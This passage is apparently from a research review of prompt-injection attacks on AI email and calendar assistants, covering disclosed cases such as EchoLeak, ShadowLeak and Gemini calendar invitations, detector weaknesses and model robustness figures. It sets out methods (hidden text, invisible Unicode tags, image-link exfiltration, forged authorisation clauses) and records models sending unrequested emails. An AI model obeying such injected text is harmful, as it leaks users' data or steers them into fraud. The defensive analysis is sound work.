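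Rehberger suggests that an assistant should propose a memory instead of saving it when the user hasn't clearly asked it to remember something. The office manager could then reject the address. This would work less well for background tasks, where she might later face a long list of proposals and approve them all.

Other controls help after a false memory has been stored. According to Microsoft's earlier documentation, memory changes left no entries in its audit logs, but by June 2026 Copilot recorded each update where security staff could search for it. Investigators can use these records to find out when a memory changed, but the records do not stop the assistant from using a false memory before someone finds it. Administrators can also turn memory off, though Microsoft says they cannot restrict what kinds of information it saves.

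Users can review and delete their saved memories. The office manager might recognise a wrong payment limit, but perhaps not a wrong address for an auditor she has never met. Microsoft tells users to delete both the saved memory and anything Copilot has inferred from their chat history. PointGuard AI's *CoSnitch Makes Copilot Leak Data and Remember Attackers (CVE-2026-24301)* reports that ending a user's sessions did not necessarily remove instructions planted in the consumer version of Copilot.

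Microsoft recommends that software check each memory for relevance, freshness and tampering before using it, and that each memory carry a record of its source. It presents both as design principles, not as existing features of Copilot. A freshness check could catch an outdated payment limit. But the false address for the auditor would pass all three checks, because it would be relevant to the office manager's request, only a month old and unaltered since the assistant saved it. To find the error, the assistant would need a record showing that the address came from a stranger's email, or would need to compare the address with the auditor's contract.

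## Documented attacks on calendar and email assistants

Most of the experiments described so far used test assistants and invented mailboxes. In 2025 and 2026, researchers also attacked finished products from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the email company Superhuman, which showed what would have worked against an ordinary user at the time. In the same years, security companies found instructions for AI assistants in real phishing emails, evidence of what criminals have tried.

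### Calendar invitations that gave Gemini instructions

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes attacks on the web, mobile and Google Assistant versions of Google's Gemini assistant. The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025 and published them that August. The attacker had to know the victim's email address and be able to send her an email or an invitation. In most demonstrations, the payload was in the title of a calendar event. When the victim asked Gemini about her upcoming events, Gemini read the attacker's title along with the others.

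Google had designed Gemini to limit what such text could do. A central model, the orchestrator, plans each task and calls separate agents for the calendar, email and home devices. These agents cannot read each other's context or start one another. But the calendar agent's results, including the title the attacker had written, went back to the orchestrator, which could then call the home agent. In many of the demonstrations, it did so only after the user's next message, such as "thank you". Rehberger used a similar delay against Copilot's memory.

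The researchers got Gemini to delete a calendar event, to open the windows and switch on the boiler in a flat, and to start a Zoom call that streamed video of the user. On Android phones, they could also make Gemini open a web page that the attacker controlled. Opening the page revealed the phone's approximate location, and another version sent the attacker the titles of six of the user's meetings by including them in the web address. An attack by email used the same method to send out the subject line of a message in the user's inbox.

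The evidence for three of the paper's 14 scenarios is less direct. For disinformation, the paper relies on Rehberger's earlier attack on Gemini's memory. For phishing and a self-spreading worm, the researchers argue from the success of their other attacks that these would be possible too. They used only their own accounts and homes, so the tests harmed nobody else.

Nassi and colleagues call these attacks "targeted" because the attacker chooses the victim and the outcome in advance. They also say that attacking more people takes almost no extra effort, since the attacker can send the same invitation to more addresses. Most of the attacks' content was therefore generic, even though the attacker chose who received it.

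A few demonstrations depended on facts about the user. An instruction to switch on the boiler works only if the user has connected a boiler to Gemini, and the email attack named the sender of the message it targeted. The researchers knew these facts because the accounts were theirs. A stranger would have to guess them, though a former friend or a burglar who had watched the flat might know them. Earlier contact with the victim could also help an attacker deliver a malicious invitation, because some calendar settings automatically add invitations only from known senders.

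### How the researchers scored the risk

Nassi and colleagues adapted a risk-assessment method from the car industry. They gave each attack a score from 0 to 3 on six factors, where a higher score means an easier attack, and took the average as its likelihood. For nearly all the attacks, the scores for equipment, expertise, window of opportunity, knowledge, preparation time and user interaction gave

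L = (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

A likelihood score of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". The researchers then combined the likelihood with the worst financial, operational, safety or privacy effect of each attack. They rated four risks critical, two very high, four high, three medium and one low. Ten of the 14 (about 71%) are therefore high or above, although the paper gives 73%.

The scale for what the attacker needs to know has four levels: only public information, the victim's email address, her password, or details of how the assistant works. None covers personal facts, such as which devices she owns or who writes to her, so the method cannot distinguish a generic attack from one tailored to a single person.

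The researchers also proposed a set of defences, which included stricter separation between agents and user confirmation for actions that follow from outside data. They estimated that an attacker would then need more expertise, a cluster of specialised processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and months of preparation:

L = (1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 ≈ 1.17

This counts as "unlikely" and leaves no risk above medium. But the limit for "unlikely" is 1.2, so one extra point on any factor would raise the average to 1.33 and return the medium risks to high. This would happen if an attacker needed less than a month to prepare. The researchers did not test the estimate by attacking a system with these defences.

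According to Google's full statement, which Nassi and colleagues published on their website, Gemini now asks for confirmation before risky operations such as controlling devices. Google also improved its detection of suspicious links and added a classifier for malicious instructions. It reran the original attacks with many variations and found the defences robust, but this was an internal test. Google calls the attack scenarios "theoretical" in the statement, although the researchers had filmed the attacks working on Google's products.

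### An invitation that exposed private meetings

Another attack by invitation became public in January 2026, five months after the first. Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026) describes how researchers at the security company Miggo put an instruction in an event's description and sent the invitation to a user. The instruction took effect only when the user asked Gemini an everyday question, such as whether she was free on Saturday. Gemini then summarised her meetings on a particular day, including private ones, and wrote the summary into the description of a new event, but told her only that the time slot was free.

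The data leaked through the new event. The Hacker News quotes Miggo as saying that the attacker could see this event in many company calendars. Outsiders cannot normally see events that someone adds to their own calendar, so the leak probably depended on how the company shared its calendars. If so, a colleague or business partner may have been better able to use the attack than a stranger.

SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reports that the attack needed no user interaction. The user did not have to click anything or accept the invitation, but she did have to ask Gemini about her schedule. Google confirmed the flaw and fixed it, and none of the three reports mentions a victim.

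Miggo's instruction resembled what users normally ask for, such as a summary of a day's meetings. It contained no facts about the user and would have worked on almost anyone who asked Gemini about their calendar. Gemini supplied all the personal data that was stolen.

A month earlier, researchers had disclosed GeminiJack, a flaw in Google's Gemini Enterprise that exposed company data in Gmail, Calendar and Docs. OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, assesses each news story about the flaw separately. It concludes from one story that the exploit was found and fixed before it did any harm, but its assessment of another describes the leak as "direct harm". Anyone counting incidents in the database could mistake a demonstration for a real attack.

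### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

The security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak on 11 June 2025. The attack used one email to make Microsoft 365 Copilot send company data to an outside server. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the company's own account, calls the attack "zero-click", meaning that the victim did not have to open the email or click a link. The victim did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email.

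The attacker could not know what the user would ask Copilot, but could write an email about subjects that come up in most companies. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* gives the examples of employee onboarding, HR guides and leaves of absence. If the user asked about taking leave, Copilot would find the attacker's email while searching for an answer and follow the instructions in it. The instructions were to pick out the most sensitive information in Copilot's context, so the attacker didn't need to know what information was there.

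*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how the attack got past several of Microsoft's defences. Microsoft's injection classifier missed the email, which read like a request to a human employee and did not mention AI. Copilot also removed outside links from its answers, but its filter missed one way of formatting them. The stolen data was in the address of an image, which the user's app tried to load as soon as it displayed the answer. The app blocked images from unknown websites but trusted a Microsoft Teams service, which fetched the address and so sent the data to the attacker. At most, the user would have noticed a broken image.

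Copilot could read the user's emails and the files she had access to, so an attack could have exposed a lot of data. SecurityWeek emphasises information from her earlier chats with Copilot, while Reddy and Gujral emphasise internal files and messages.

Aim Security reported the problem to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and rated it critical in a June advisory. Reddy and Gujral's timeline shows about four months between the report and the full fix, although they describe the patches as an emergency response. Microsoft said there was no evidence that anyone had used the attack.

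Reddy and Gujral also call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, though it had no known victims and was real only in that it affected a real product. Their claim that it was the first injection to extract data from an AI system in commercial use is doubtful, since Rehberger had already made ChatGPT's macOS app leak conversations in 2024.

EchoLeak sent an email to the victim's address and used a common HR topic to trigger the attack. An attacker who knew the name of a confidential project could have written about that instead, which would have made the email relevant only to people working on the project, but the demonstration did not need this knowledge.

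Aim Labs, the company's research group, warns that any application that uses a language model and accepts untrusted input might be vulnerable to similar attacks. The company sells a product to prevent such attacks, but later cases support the warning.

### ShadowLeak and the Superhuman leak

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that searches many sources and writes a report. The user had to connect the agent to Gmail and give it a research task that involved her inbox. One email could then make the agent collect sensitive data and send it to the attacker. The attacker hid the instructions in the email's formatting code, as tiny or white text.

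In ShadowLeak, the stolen data left from OpenAI's servers and never passed through the employer's network. EchoLeak required the user's own app to load an image, which her employer could at least in principle have detected or blocked.

According to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025), Radware reported the attack to OpenAI on 18 June 2025 and OpenAI patched it in early August. Radware's advisory, published on 18 September, says that OpenAI had confirmed and fixed the flaw. Neither account describes any real victims.

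The email about restructuring materials that OpenAI later reproduced appears to come from this research. The attacker needed some luck, because the attack depended on the user asking the assistant to research their inbox, which most people probably do less often than they ask about their calendar.

In January 2026, the security company PromptArmor reported that it had demonstrated a similar leak from Superhuman's email app. When a user asked the app's assistant to summarise recent mail, one malicious email made it submit the contents of dozens of other messages, including financial, legal and medical information, to a Google form that the attacker controlled. The user did not have to open the malicious email. The app restricted which websites it would contact but allowed requests to Google, much as Microsoft's had allowed requests to Teams. Superhuman fixed the problem after PromptArmor's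 report.

The Superhuman attack depended less on luck than ShadowLeak because a summary of recent mail is among the most common requests an email assistant receives. The office manager asks for one every morning. An attacker who knows only that she uses such an assistant can be fairly confident that it will read the malicious message within a day.

### A hidden channel between ChatGPT accounts

In September 2026, the security company Check Point described an attack that reached a user's email without the attacker sending her an email. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways to deliver the attacker's instruction. The user could paste a prompt from someone else, open a shared conversation that contained the instruction, or use a custom version of ChatGPT whose creator had hidden it in the settings.

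ChatGPT runs each session's code in a separate environment that is supposed to be isolated from the others. Check Point found that all of these environments could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and could leave short messages in its records. The instruction told the victim's session to look there for commands. When the victim next sent an ordinary message, ChatGPT answered it, ran the attacker's command in the background and left the result for the attacker's account to collect.

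In the demonstration, ChatGPT retrieved emails from the victim's connected Gmail account. OffSeq's *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox* (2026) adds that the attack could expose her conversation history. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that Check Point calls this kind of flaw a "coerced insider", because the attacker persuades an agent that already has access.

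OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the service involved, and the channel was no longer available when Check Point finished its report. Security Arsenal found no reports of real attackers using the channel.

This case is harder to classify than the others because the prompt can reach the user in three ways. An attacker can send a shared conversation to one chosen person, but a custom version of ChatGPT affects anyone who uses it. If the user pastes the prompt herself, the assistant receives it as her own request, so the attack is not strictly an indirect prompt injection. With all three, the initial instruction needed no facts about her, and any ordinary message could activate it.

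However, the attacker could leave new commands after seeing the first results. The first command might retrieve a list of recent emails, and the next might retrieve every email from the office manager's supplier. The attack would become account-bound after it started, so the attacker would need no research beforehand. The published reports describe the channel that would make this possible, but not a sequence of commands adapted to one victim.

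### From demonstrations to real phishing emails

Researchers had also shown that a hidden instruction could change an email summary without stealing data. iTnews' *Google Gemini for Workspace vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* describes a demonstration reported in July 2025. The email contained white text on a white background, and when the user asked Gemini to summarise it, the summary included a fake security warning. ReversingLabs describes a test in which hidden text told an email summariser to ignore the visible message and summarise the hidden one.

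Kumar's *PromptSpy*, published by the security company Forcepoint, examines prompt injection in email systems where several agents divide tasks such as profiling users and drafting messages. One agent's output becomes another's input, so an injected instruction could spread beyond the agent that first reads it. This is laboratory research and not evidence of attacks on real users.

In October 2026, the email-security company Barracuda reported hidden instructions in real phishing emails. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign aimed at both the recipient and her assistant. The recipient saw a password-protected attachment and the password for it. Opening the attachment would lead to malware or the theft of her login details. If she ignored the email, the hidden text could still get her assistant to describe it as legitimate or urgent.

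Another example would be more dangerous for somebody like the office manager. An invoice email contained a hidden instruction for the assistant to falsely list changing a supplier's payment details as a priority in its summary. In *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, Arntz (2026) points out that this turns the attacker's request into the assistant's recommendation. The assistant would not need permission to send anything, because the office manager would make the change herself.

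Neither account mentions an invoice number, a supplier's name or any other fact about a particular recipient. The campaign email's "From" and "To" fields did show the same mailbox, which may look personal. If this was the recipient's own address, the attacker had adapted each copy, which software can do automatically. But phishers also send emails from a stolen account to itself and blind-copy the real recipients, in which case the text could have been the same for everyone. The published descriptions fit both explanations.

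Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. The hidden text may never have reached an assistant, since Arntz notes that this depends on how each product extracts text from an email. Neither account reports that an assistant followed the instructions or that anyone lost money. The findings are good evidence that attackers are trying the method, but weak evidence that it works. Barracuda also has a commercial interest in the subject, and its earlier report on attacks against AI tools, *Threat Spotlight* (2025), promotes the company's own email protection.

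### Real emails aimed at security filters

Other real emails contain text meant for the AI systems that screen messages before delivery. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* reports on phishing emails that the security company Sublime Security described in May 2026. The senders had added long passages of harmless text, such as a sportswear newsletter or an entire romance novel, in a font too small to read. They apparently hoped an AI filter would judge the email by this text and let it through.

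Luke Wescott, an engineer at Sublime, had seen a few dozen distinct cases in the week of the interview, but none that worked. This is the only count of real emails among these reports. It is weak evidence about personalised injection, because the emails targeted filters and the added text had nothing to do with the recipient. Most of the added text was not an instruction, so it is debatable whether these emails count as prompt injections.

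SC Media describes a clearer case, found by the security company StrongestLayer. An email contained a malicious attachment and a hidden instruction for a language model to classify the email as harmless, describing it as a standard invoice notice from a business partner. That description would suit almost any company. A filter misled by the instruction would deliver the email, but the recipient would still have to open the attachment.

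### No confirmed crime using a victim's details

None of these accounts describes a confirmed crime in which an injection used facts about a particular victim. The Barracuda campaign comes closest to a crime against assistant users, but the published descriptions mention no personal facts or known losses. The attacks on Gemini, Copilot, ChatGPT and Superhuman were demonstrations.

Criminals with access to a mailbox may have little need for injections. Chadha's *Your email knows where your money is* describes a simulation by Barracuda in which the attacker had taken over an employee's account and could instruct Copilot directly. Copilot helped the attacker identify the chief executive and write a phishing email in the employee's style. The chief executive clicked the link, which gave the attacker access to a second account. Copilot found a pending payment of $247,500 there, and the attacker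 persuaded the finance team to send it to a different bank account.

The simulated fraud used a real conversation, a real payment and the chief executive's usual tone, so it was far more personal than any of the injections described here. But it was not personalised prompt injection, because the attacker deceived people rather than the assistant. If a real company were defrauded this way, a news report might well still call it an AI attack.

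Attacks could have gone unnoticed, so the lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that there have been none. A victim of EchoLeak would have seen only a broken image, and a victim of the Miggo attack would have received a normal answer about Saturday. Security Arsenal notes that the Check Point attack left no malicious program on the victim's computer and sent data only to OpenAI's own addresses, which most companies allow. A victim who later discovered that an outsider knew about her meetings might not suspect her assistant.

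### How the cases compare

The table leaves out GeminiJack and the summary demonstrations. The dates are those of public disclosure.

| Case | Evidence | Delivery | Facts about the user in the content | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Demonstration | Email to a known address | None | A question on a common HR topic |
| *Invitation Is All You Need!*, August 2025 | Demonstration | Invitation or email to a known address | Usually none; a few home devices and one sender | A question about events or email, often followed by a second message |
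| ShadowLeak, September 2025 | Demonstration | Email to a known address | None | A research task involving the inbox |
| Superhuman, January 2026 | Demonstration | Email to a known address | None | A request to summarise recent mail |
| Miggo's calendar attack, January 2026 | Demonstration | Invitation to a known address | None | A question about the user's schedule |
| Emails with filler text, May 2026 | Real emails | Phishing email | None | An automatic security scan |
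| Check Point's ChatGPT attack, September 2026 | Demonstration | Pasted prompt, shared conversation or custom ChatGPT | None at first | Any ordinary message |
| Barracuda's phishing campaign, October 2026 | Real emails | Phishing email | None reported, except possibly the recipient's address | A request to summarise the inbox |

None of the real emails described here mentions a recipient's suppliers, colleagues or past activity, as some probably would if personalised injection were already common. The clearest personal facts are in the research by Nassi and colleagues, who took them from their own homes and inboxes. Apart from Rehberger's email to three Copilot users, no case had a trigger that depended on who the user was. These cases therefore do not support the claim that such attacks are already common.

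The cases are not a random sample, though. Researchers who report a flaw only have to show that it exists, so they have little reason to collect personal details when a generic message works. Security companies are also more likely to notice a message sent to thousands of people than one written for one person. Both effects would make personalised attacks look rarer than they are, but the table cannot show by how much.

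The demonstrations also suggest why personalised attacks might really be rare. A generic message and an email address were usually enough against these products. An attacker would have gained little by looking up the office manager's invoices when a message that suited any office could make her assistant reveal them.

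## Why general detectors miss tailored messages

A generic message becomes less useful to attackers once filters recognise it, because every copy looks much the same. Google added a classifier for malicious instructions after the calendar attacks, and Microsoft runs several on Copilot's input. These filters have much less to recognise in a message written for one person.

### What general detectors look for

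Most general detectors look for one or more of these signs:

- override phrases, such as an order to ignore all earlier instructions
- hidden text, such as white letters on a white background
- odd encodings, such as scrambled spelling or characters that a screen doesn't display
- resemblance to attacks that the developer has already collected

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which several kinds of detector protected a simulated email assistant. Prompt Shield, a Microsoft product, is a classifier trained on labelled examples. Another detector was a language model instructed to judge each email. A third, TaskTracker, compares a model's internal activity before and after it reads outside text, and treats certain changes as a sign that the model has drifted from the user's task.

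Many attacks show these signs. The top-ranked teams in the contest often imitated the markers that separate a user's words from other text. They also mixed languages, disguised characters and added web-style formatting.

### What a search for invisible characters caught

In September 2026, Microsoft described a detector for one of these signs, a rule that flagged any email containing Unicode "tag" characters. Unicode is the standard that gives every character a number, and its tag characters mirror the ordinary alphabet but aren't displayed by most programs. An attacker can use them to write an instruction that the user won't see but her assistant may read.

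The first version also matched harmless emails containing the flag emojis of England, Scotland or Wales, because those emojis contain tag characters. Once Microsoft excluded these emojis, most of the remaining matches came from security software, mailbox providers and researchers testing the technique. On 9 February 2026, daily matches rose from about 21,000 to more than 1.3 million.

The emails Microsoft sampled were ordinary phishing emails about business loans and contained no instructions for an AI assistant. The senders had put an invisible character inside words such as "funding" so that filters would not recognise them. They used the technique heavily for about three months. Other layers of Microsoft's protection, such as checks on the sender's reputation, flagged more than 99% of the messages without relying on the invisible characters.

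The rule found a campaign it wasn't designed to find. It works because hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to put these characters in an email, so they are suspicious whoever the recipient is. Software can also remove them before the text reaches an assistant. But an attacker doesn't need to hide text that the office manager would find ordinary, such as a false request from her finance director in plain English.

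### Emails that differ in one clause

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested whether detectors could recognise a false claim of permission in otherwise ordinary business email. They used a language model to generate 4,200 pairs of emails, with the two emails in each pair identical except for one clause. In one pair, a colleague in the contracts department sends a draft supplier agreement. One version says that company rules already authorise the recipient's assistant to send acknowledgements. The other says only that an automated reply would be fine.

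The generating model had instructions to avoid override phrases, encoded text and direct orders to the assistant. Both versions had to mention the assistant or an automated reply, so that such a mention alone would not reveal the attack. They also had to be similar in length and tone.

The researchers then ran two of Meta's injection classifiers, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on all 8,400 emails. They measured the results by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless email. A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

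Neither classifier separated the two kinds of email well enough to be useful. Prompt Guard's AUROC was 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2's was 0.59, while random guessing would score 0.5. With so many emails, chance would rarely move either figure by more than about 0.01, so both differed from random guessing. Prompt Guard tended to rate the harmless version as slightly more suspicious.

### Whether the test was fair

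The test removed the signs that injection classifiers learn to detect, so it is a poor measure of how well the two classifiers do their intended job. A classifier could score low on this test and still score high on emails that contain override phrases. Both classifiers also come from the same developer, and other detectors might have done better.

The test is fairer as a check on how far a company can rely on such a classifier. A company that installs one to protect its email assistant presumably wants to stop false approvals as well as override phrases, and an attacker can use either.

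A new classifier could probably learn to separate these pairs. Every claim of prior authorisation in the dataset was false, so a classifier that flagged all such claims would score well. But in a real office many of these claims are true, and the classifier would also flag emails where a manager has approved the refund or a customer has agreed the date by phone, as often happens.

### Spam and phishing filters

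Wu and colleagues ran a similar test with email filters. They gave the 120 messages about invented mailbox faults to the four most-downloaded spam and phishing classifiers for email text on Hugging Face. The classifiers flagged 6, 8, 9 and 11 messages, or 5.00% to 9.17%.

The researchers did not report how often the same classifiers flag harmless mail. If a classifier also flags 5% of ordinary emails, flagging 5% of the attacks is no better than chance. The classifiers processed only text, whereas a commercial filter may also check the sender, the links and the sending server. Those checks caught nearly all of the loan campaign, but they would be less useful against one email from a supplier's genuine account.

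Two detectors based on general language models also did little to stop the attacks, reducing the overall success rate from 73.54% to about 71% and 70%. The messages were not personalised, but a detector can't tell from the wording whether a mailbox is really full.

### The same text for two users

Suppose two office managers at different firms receive the same email from an auditor asking for copies of recent invoices. One has hired the auditor and told her assistant to send whatever he needs, so the assistant should send the invoices. The other has never heard of him and has asked only for a summary, so sending them would be a data leak.

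A detector that reads only a message's text gives the same answer whoever receives it, but the correct answer can depend on the recipient. If the same text is an attack when sent to one user and harmless when sent to another, the detector must be wrong for one of them. More training data would not change this, because the missing information isn't in the text.

The size of the problem depends on how often the text is legitimate. Let *q* be the share of recipients for whom it is. The best that a text-only detector can do is to choose the more common label for everyone, and its error rate is then

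min(q, 1 − q)

Messages with instructions in invisible characters are almost always attacks, so a detector can flag them all and almost never be wrong. A polite request from an auditor might be harmless 90% of the time. If a detector has to give every copy of that request the same label, "harmless" is the most accurate choice, but it misses every attack that uses the same text. An attacker who imitates ordinary business email is choosing text that is usually harmless when others send it.

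For the same reason, tailoring is a problem for detectors even when it makes an assistant only slightly more likely to comply. Real names, invoice numbers and meetings make a message resemble the user's legitimate mail, and the detector has no records to check them against.

A detector can avoid part of this problem by also reading the user's request. It could then tell whether the office manager asked for a summary or told her assistant to send the invoices. It still could not tell from the request whether a claimed approval was real.

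### A model trained to resist injections

Developers can also train the assistant's own model to resist injections. Unlike a text-only detector, the model receives the user's request. To test whether such training helps, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used their paired emails to compare LLaMA-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, with SecAlign-70B, a version of it trained further to resist injections.

Each model received every email twice, with a different user request each time. The restrictive request authorised only reading, for example to summarise pending legal emails, while the permissive one authorised replies. The system prompt allowed the assistant to send email when appropriate. The table shows how often each model sent an email.

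| Model | Restrictive request, neutral email | Restrictive request, false authorisation | Permissive request, neutral email | Permissive request, false authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign-70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

With the restrictive request, the correct rate was 0%. Both models were far above that, and the model with the additional training was about 35 percentage points higher than the other. The researchers suggest that this training may have suppressed responses to familiar injection patterns, or been based on a simpler setting in which the assistant should never act on outside text, but they did not test either explanation.

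The false authorisation made little difference, raising LLaMA's rate by 4.2 points and SecAlign's by 3.1. Both models mostly failed because they sent replies the user had not requested, whether or not the email claimed permission. The result is therefore better evidence that the models judge delegation poorly than that the email deceived them.

Stronger models can do much better. Unrevised emails from this set almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so an email that gets past a classifier may still fail against the assistant. However, the revised versions with forged quotations nearly always worked.

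In a second test, the researchers gave LLaMA and SecAlign about 4,300 injections that people had written for the LLMail-Inject contest and told the models to summarise the emails and flag anything suspicious. Neither model sent an email. LLaMA flagged 89.8% of the injections, while SecAlign flagged only 54.6%.

SecAlign thus ignored many attacks without reporting them. This prevents the immediate harm, but leaves the user unaware that somebody is trying to manipulate her assistant. This matters more when the attacker is targeting her specifically, because he is likely to try again with a different message.

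### A limit that applies to the assistant too

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof about genuine and forged approvals extends the argument from detectors to assistants. If a genuine request and a forgery look identical, an assistant that acts with probability *p* errs with probability *p* on the forgery and 1 − *p* on the genuine request, so at least one of these error rates is 50% or higher. The full version covers an assistant that uses everything it has, including the user's request, past conversations, memory and the results of any checks.

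In this version, *w* is the true state of the world, including who really wrote each message. The assistant sees only an observation,

O_V(w) = (z_V(w), u_V(w))

where *V* is the set of checks available to it, z_V(w) is what those checks have confirmed, and u_V(w) is everything it has not confirmed. The result holds for any two states with the same observation, if the action is appropriate in one and an attacker can bring about the other, where it is not.

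For example, a cautious assistant with *p* = 0.2 would carry out 20% of the forged requests and block 80% of the genuine ones. A trusting assistant with *p* = 0.9 would carry out 90% of the forged requests and block only 10% of the genuine ones. Training can change *p* but can't reduce both errors while the observations stay the same.

A text-only detector is an extreme case because its only input is the message. It can't distinguish between the cases of the two office managers, because the message is identical in both. An assistant that can see that one of them hired the auditor has different information in each case.

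Whether an indistinguishable pair exists depends on what the assistant can verify and what the attacker can control, and the proof does not show that one exists for every assistant. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that such pairs will become more common as assistants work with less supervision, but this is a prediction, and the claim in their paper's title, *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, depends on it. A further result is that if every available set of checks leaves at least one such pair, no choice among them avoids the problem. That condition would also have to be established for each system.

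The 50% is also not an overall error rate. Suppose that, among messages that look identical to the assistant, a share α are attacks. The assistant's overall error rate on them is then

αp + (1 − α)(1 − p)

If one in 1,000 messages is an attack, an assistant that acts on all of them is wrong 0.1% of the time. That error rate may be acceptable for confirming a meeting, but not for changing a supplier's bank details. An attacker can also raise α, the share of messages that are attacks, by sending more forgeries.

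Finally, the proof takes as given a norm that classifies an action as appropriate or not in each state. It provides no way to decide whether, for instance, a vague request to "deal with my email" covers sending an invoice.

### False alarms in an invented inbox

The rarity of attacks creates another difficulty for detectors. Suppose that the office manager receives 10,000 emails a year, of which 10 are injections and 9,990 are harmless. Let *r* be the share of emails that are attacks, *t* the share of attacks that the detector flags, and *f* the share of harmless emails that it flags. The probability that a flagged email is really an attack is

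P(attack | flagged) = rt / (rt + (1 − r)f)

Abdelnabi and colleagues set the detectors in their contest to flag less than 5% of harmless emails, so 5% is a reasonable starting value for *f*. The other figures are invented. In this example, the detector catches nine of ten generic attacks but only one of ten tailored ones.

| Attacks | Harmless emails flagged | Real attacks flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
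|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 5% | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% |
| Tailored | 5% | 1 | about 500 | 0.2% |
| Generic | 0.1% | 9 | about 10 | 47% |
| Tailored | 0.1% | 1 | about 10 | 9% |

At a 5% false-positive rate, the office manager would see about two false alarms every working day. Even if all the attacks were generic, only about one alarm in 57 would be real, and she would probably soon stop reading them. At 0.1%, she would see fewer than one false alarm a month. The detector would then be worth having against generic attacks, but it would still miss nine of the ten tailored ones. The last two rows are optimistic, because a stricter threshold usually misses more attacks.

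Making the detector more sensitive to tailored messages creates a different problem. If it flagged every email that mentions an earlier approval or agreement, and all 10 attacks and 300 of the harmless emails did so, it would catch every attack, but only about 3% of its alarms would be real. The 300 false alarms would be emails about approvals, contracts and payments, which are likely to be among those she most needs her assistant to handle.

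### Evidence that models resist many attacks

If a detector misses a malicious message, it matters less when the assistant doesn't follow the message's instructions, and there is good evidence that current models resist most general attacks. In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran at the security company Gray Swan, only about 3% of attempts succeeded, even though the attackers knew a lot about each conversation.

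That low 3% success rate is less impressive than it looks because Dziemian and colleagues counted every message to a model as an attempt. Participants submitted only 67,634 attempts for judging, usually after seeing the model's reply, and 12.8% of those succeeded. The 3% may also understate how often models carried out the harmful action, because in most scenarios an attack failed if it left any trace in the assistant's final answer.

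The success rate also stayed roughly constant during the competition. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that more effort always produced more successes. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that succeeded against the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, worked on each of the other models in 44% to 81% of cases. An attacker with one of these texts could have reused it widely without researching any of the targets, though a detector could also learn to recognise it.

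The competition provides less evidence about tailored messages because the harmful actions its designers chose, though related to the assistant's task, were always clearly against the user's interests. One example was marking an email about an urgent contract deadline as read. Dziemian and colleagues left it to future work to vary how closely the harmful action fits the task. They did not test requests that would be legitimate for many users, like the auditor's.

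Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Newer models do better on the benchmark based on the competition. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. In a separate test with 129 browser scenarios, the rate for Opus 5 was 3.7% without added safeguards and zero with two. One safeguard scans incoming text for hidden instructions and the other blocks dangerous actions, so a general detector may have contributed to this result. But 129 scenarios are too few to rule out a true rate of 1% or 2%.

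OpenAI's figures are similar. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates of 2.94% to 3.77% for indirect attacks on the three GPT-5.6 models. Luna had the lowest rate, 2.94%, but when Chang and colleagues used it in their rewriting experiment, seven of their 40 rewritten attacks (17.5%) succeeded. The two tests used different tasks, so the gap may have several causes, but it suggests that a model with a low average can still be vulnerable to attacks that fit the user's task.

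Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September. The model was the company's most robust so far on an external benchmark of indirect injections. In a separate audit of its behaviour, however, it was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. The audit did not test injected emails, but false authorisation is the method that worked so well in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments. A model can apparently improve at resisting injections in general without improving at resisting false claims of authorisation.

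### Adapting to a defence, an agent or a user

A test of "adaptive" attacks does not necessarily test personalised ones, because attackers may adapt to the defence rather than the user, as they did in LLMail-Inject. Participants knew which detectors they faced and could submit as many emails as they liked, but they all attacked the same invented mailbox, and the simulated user's request was fixed for each level.

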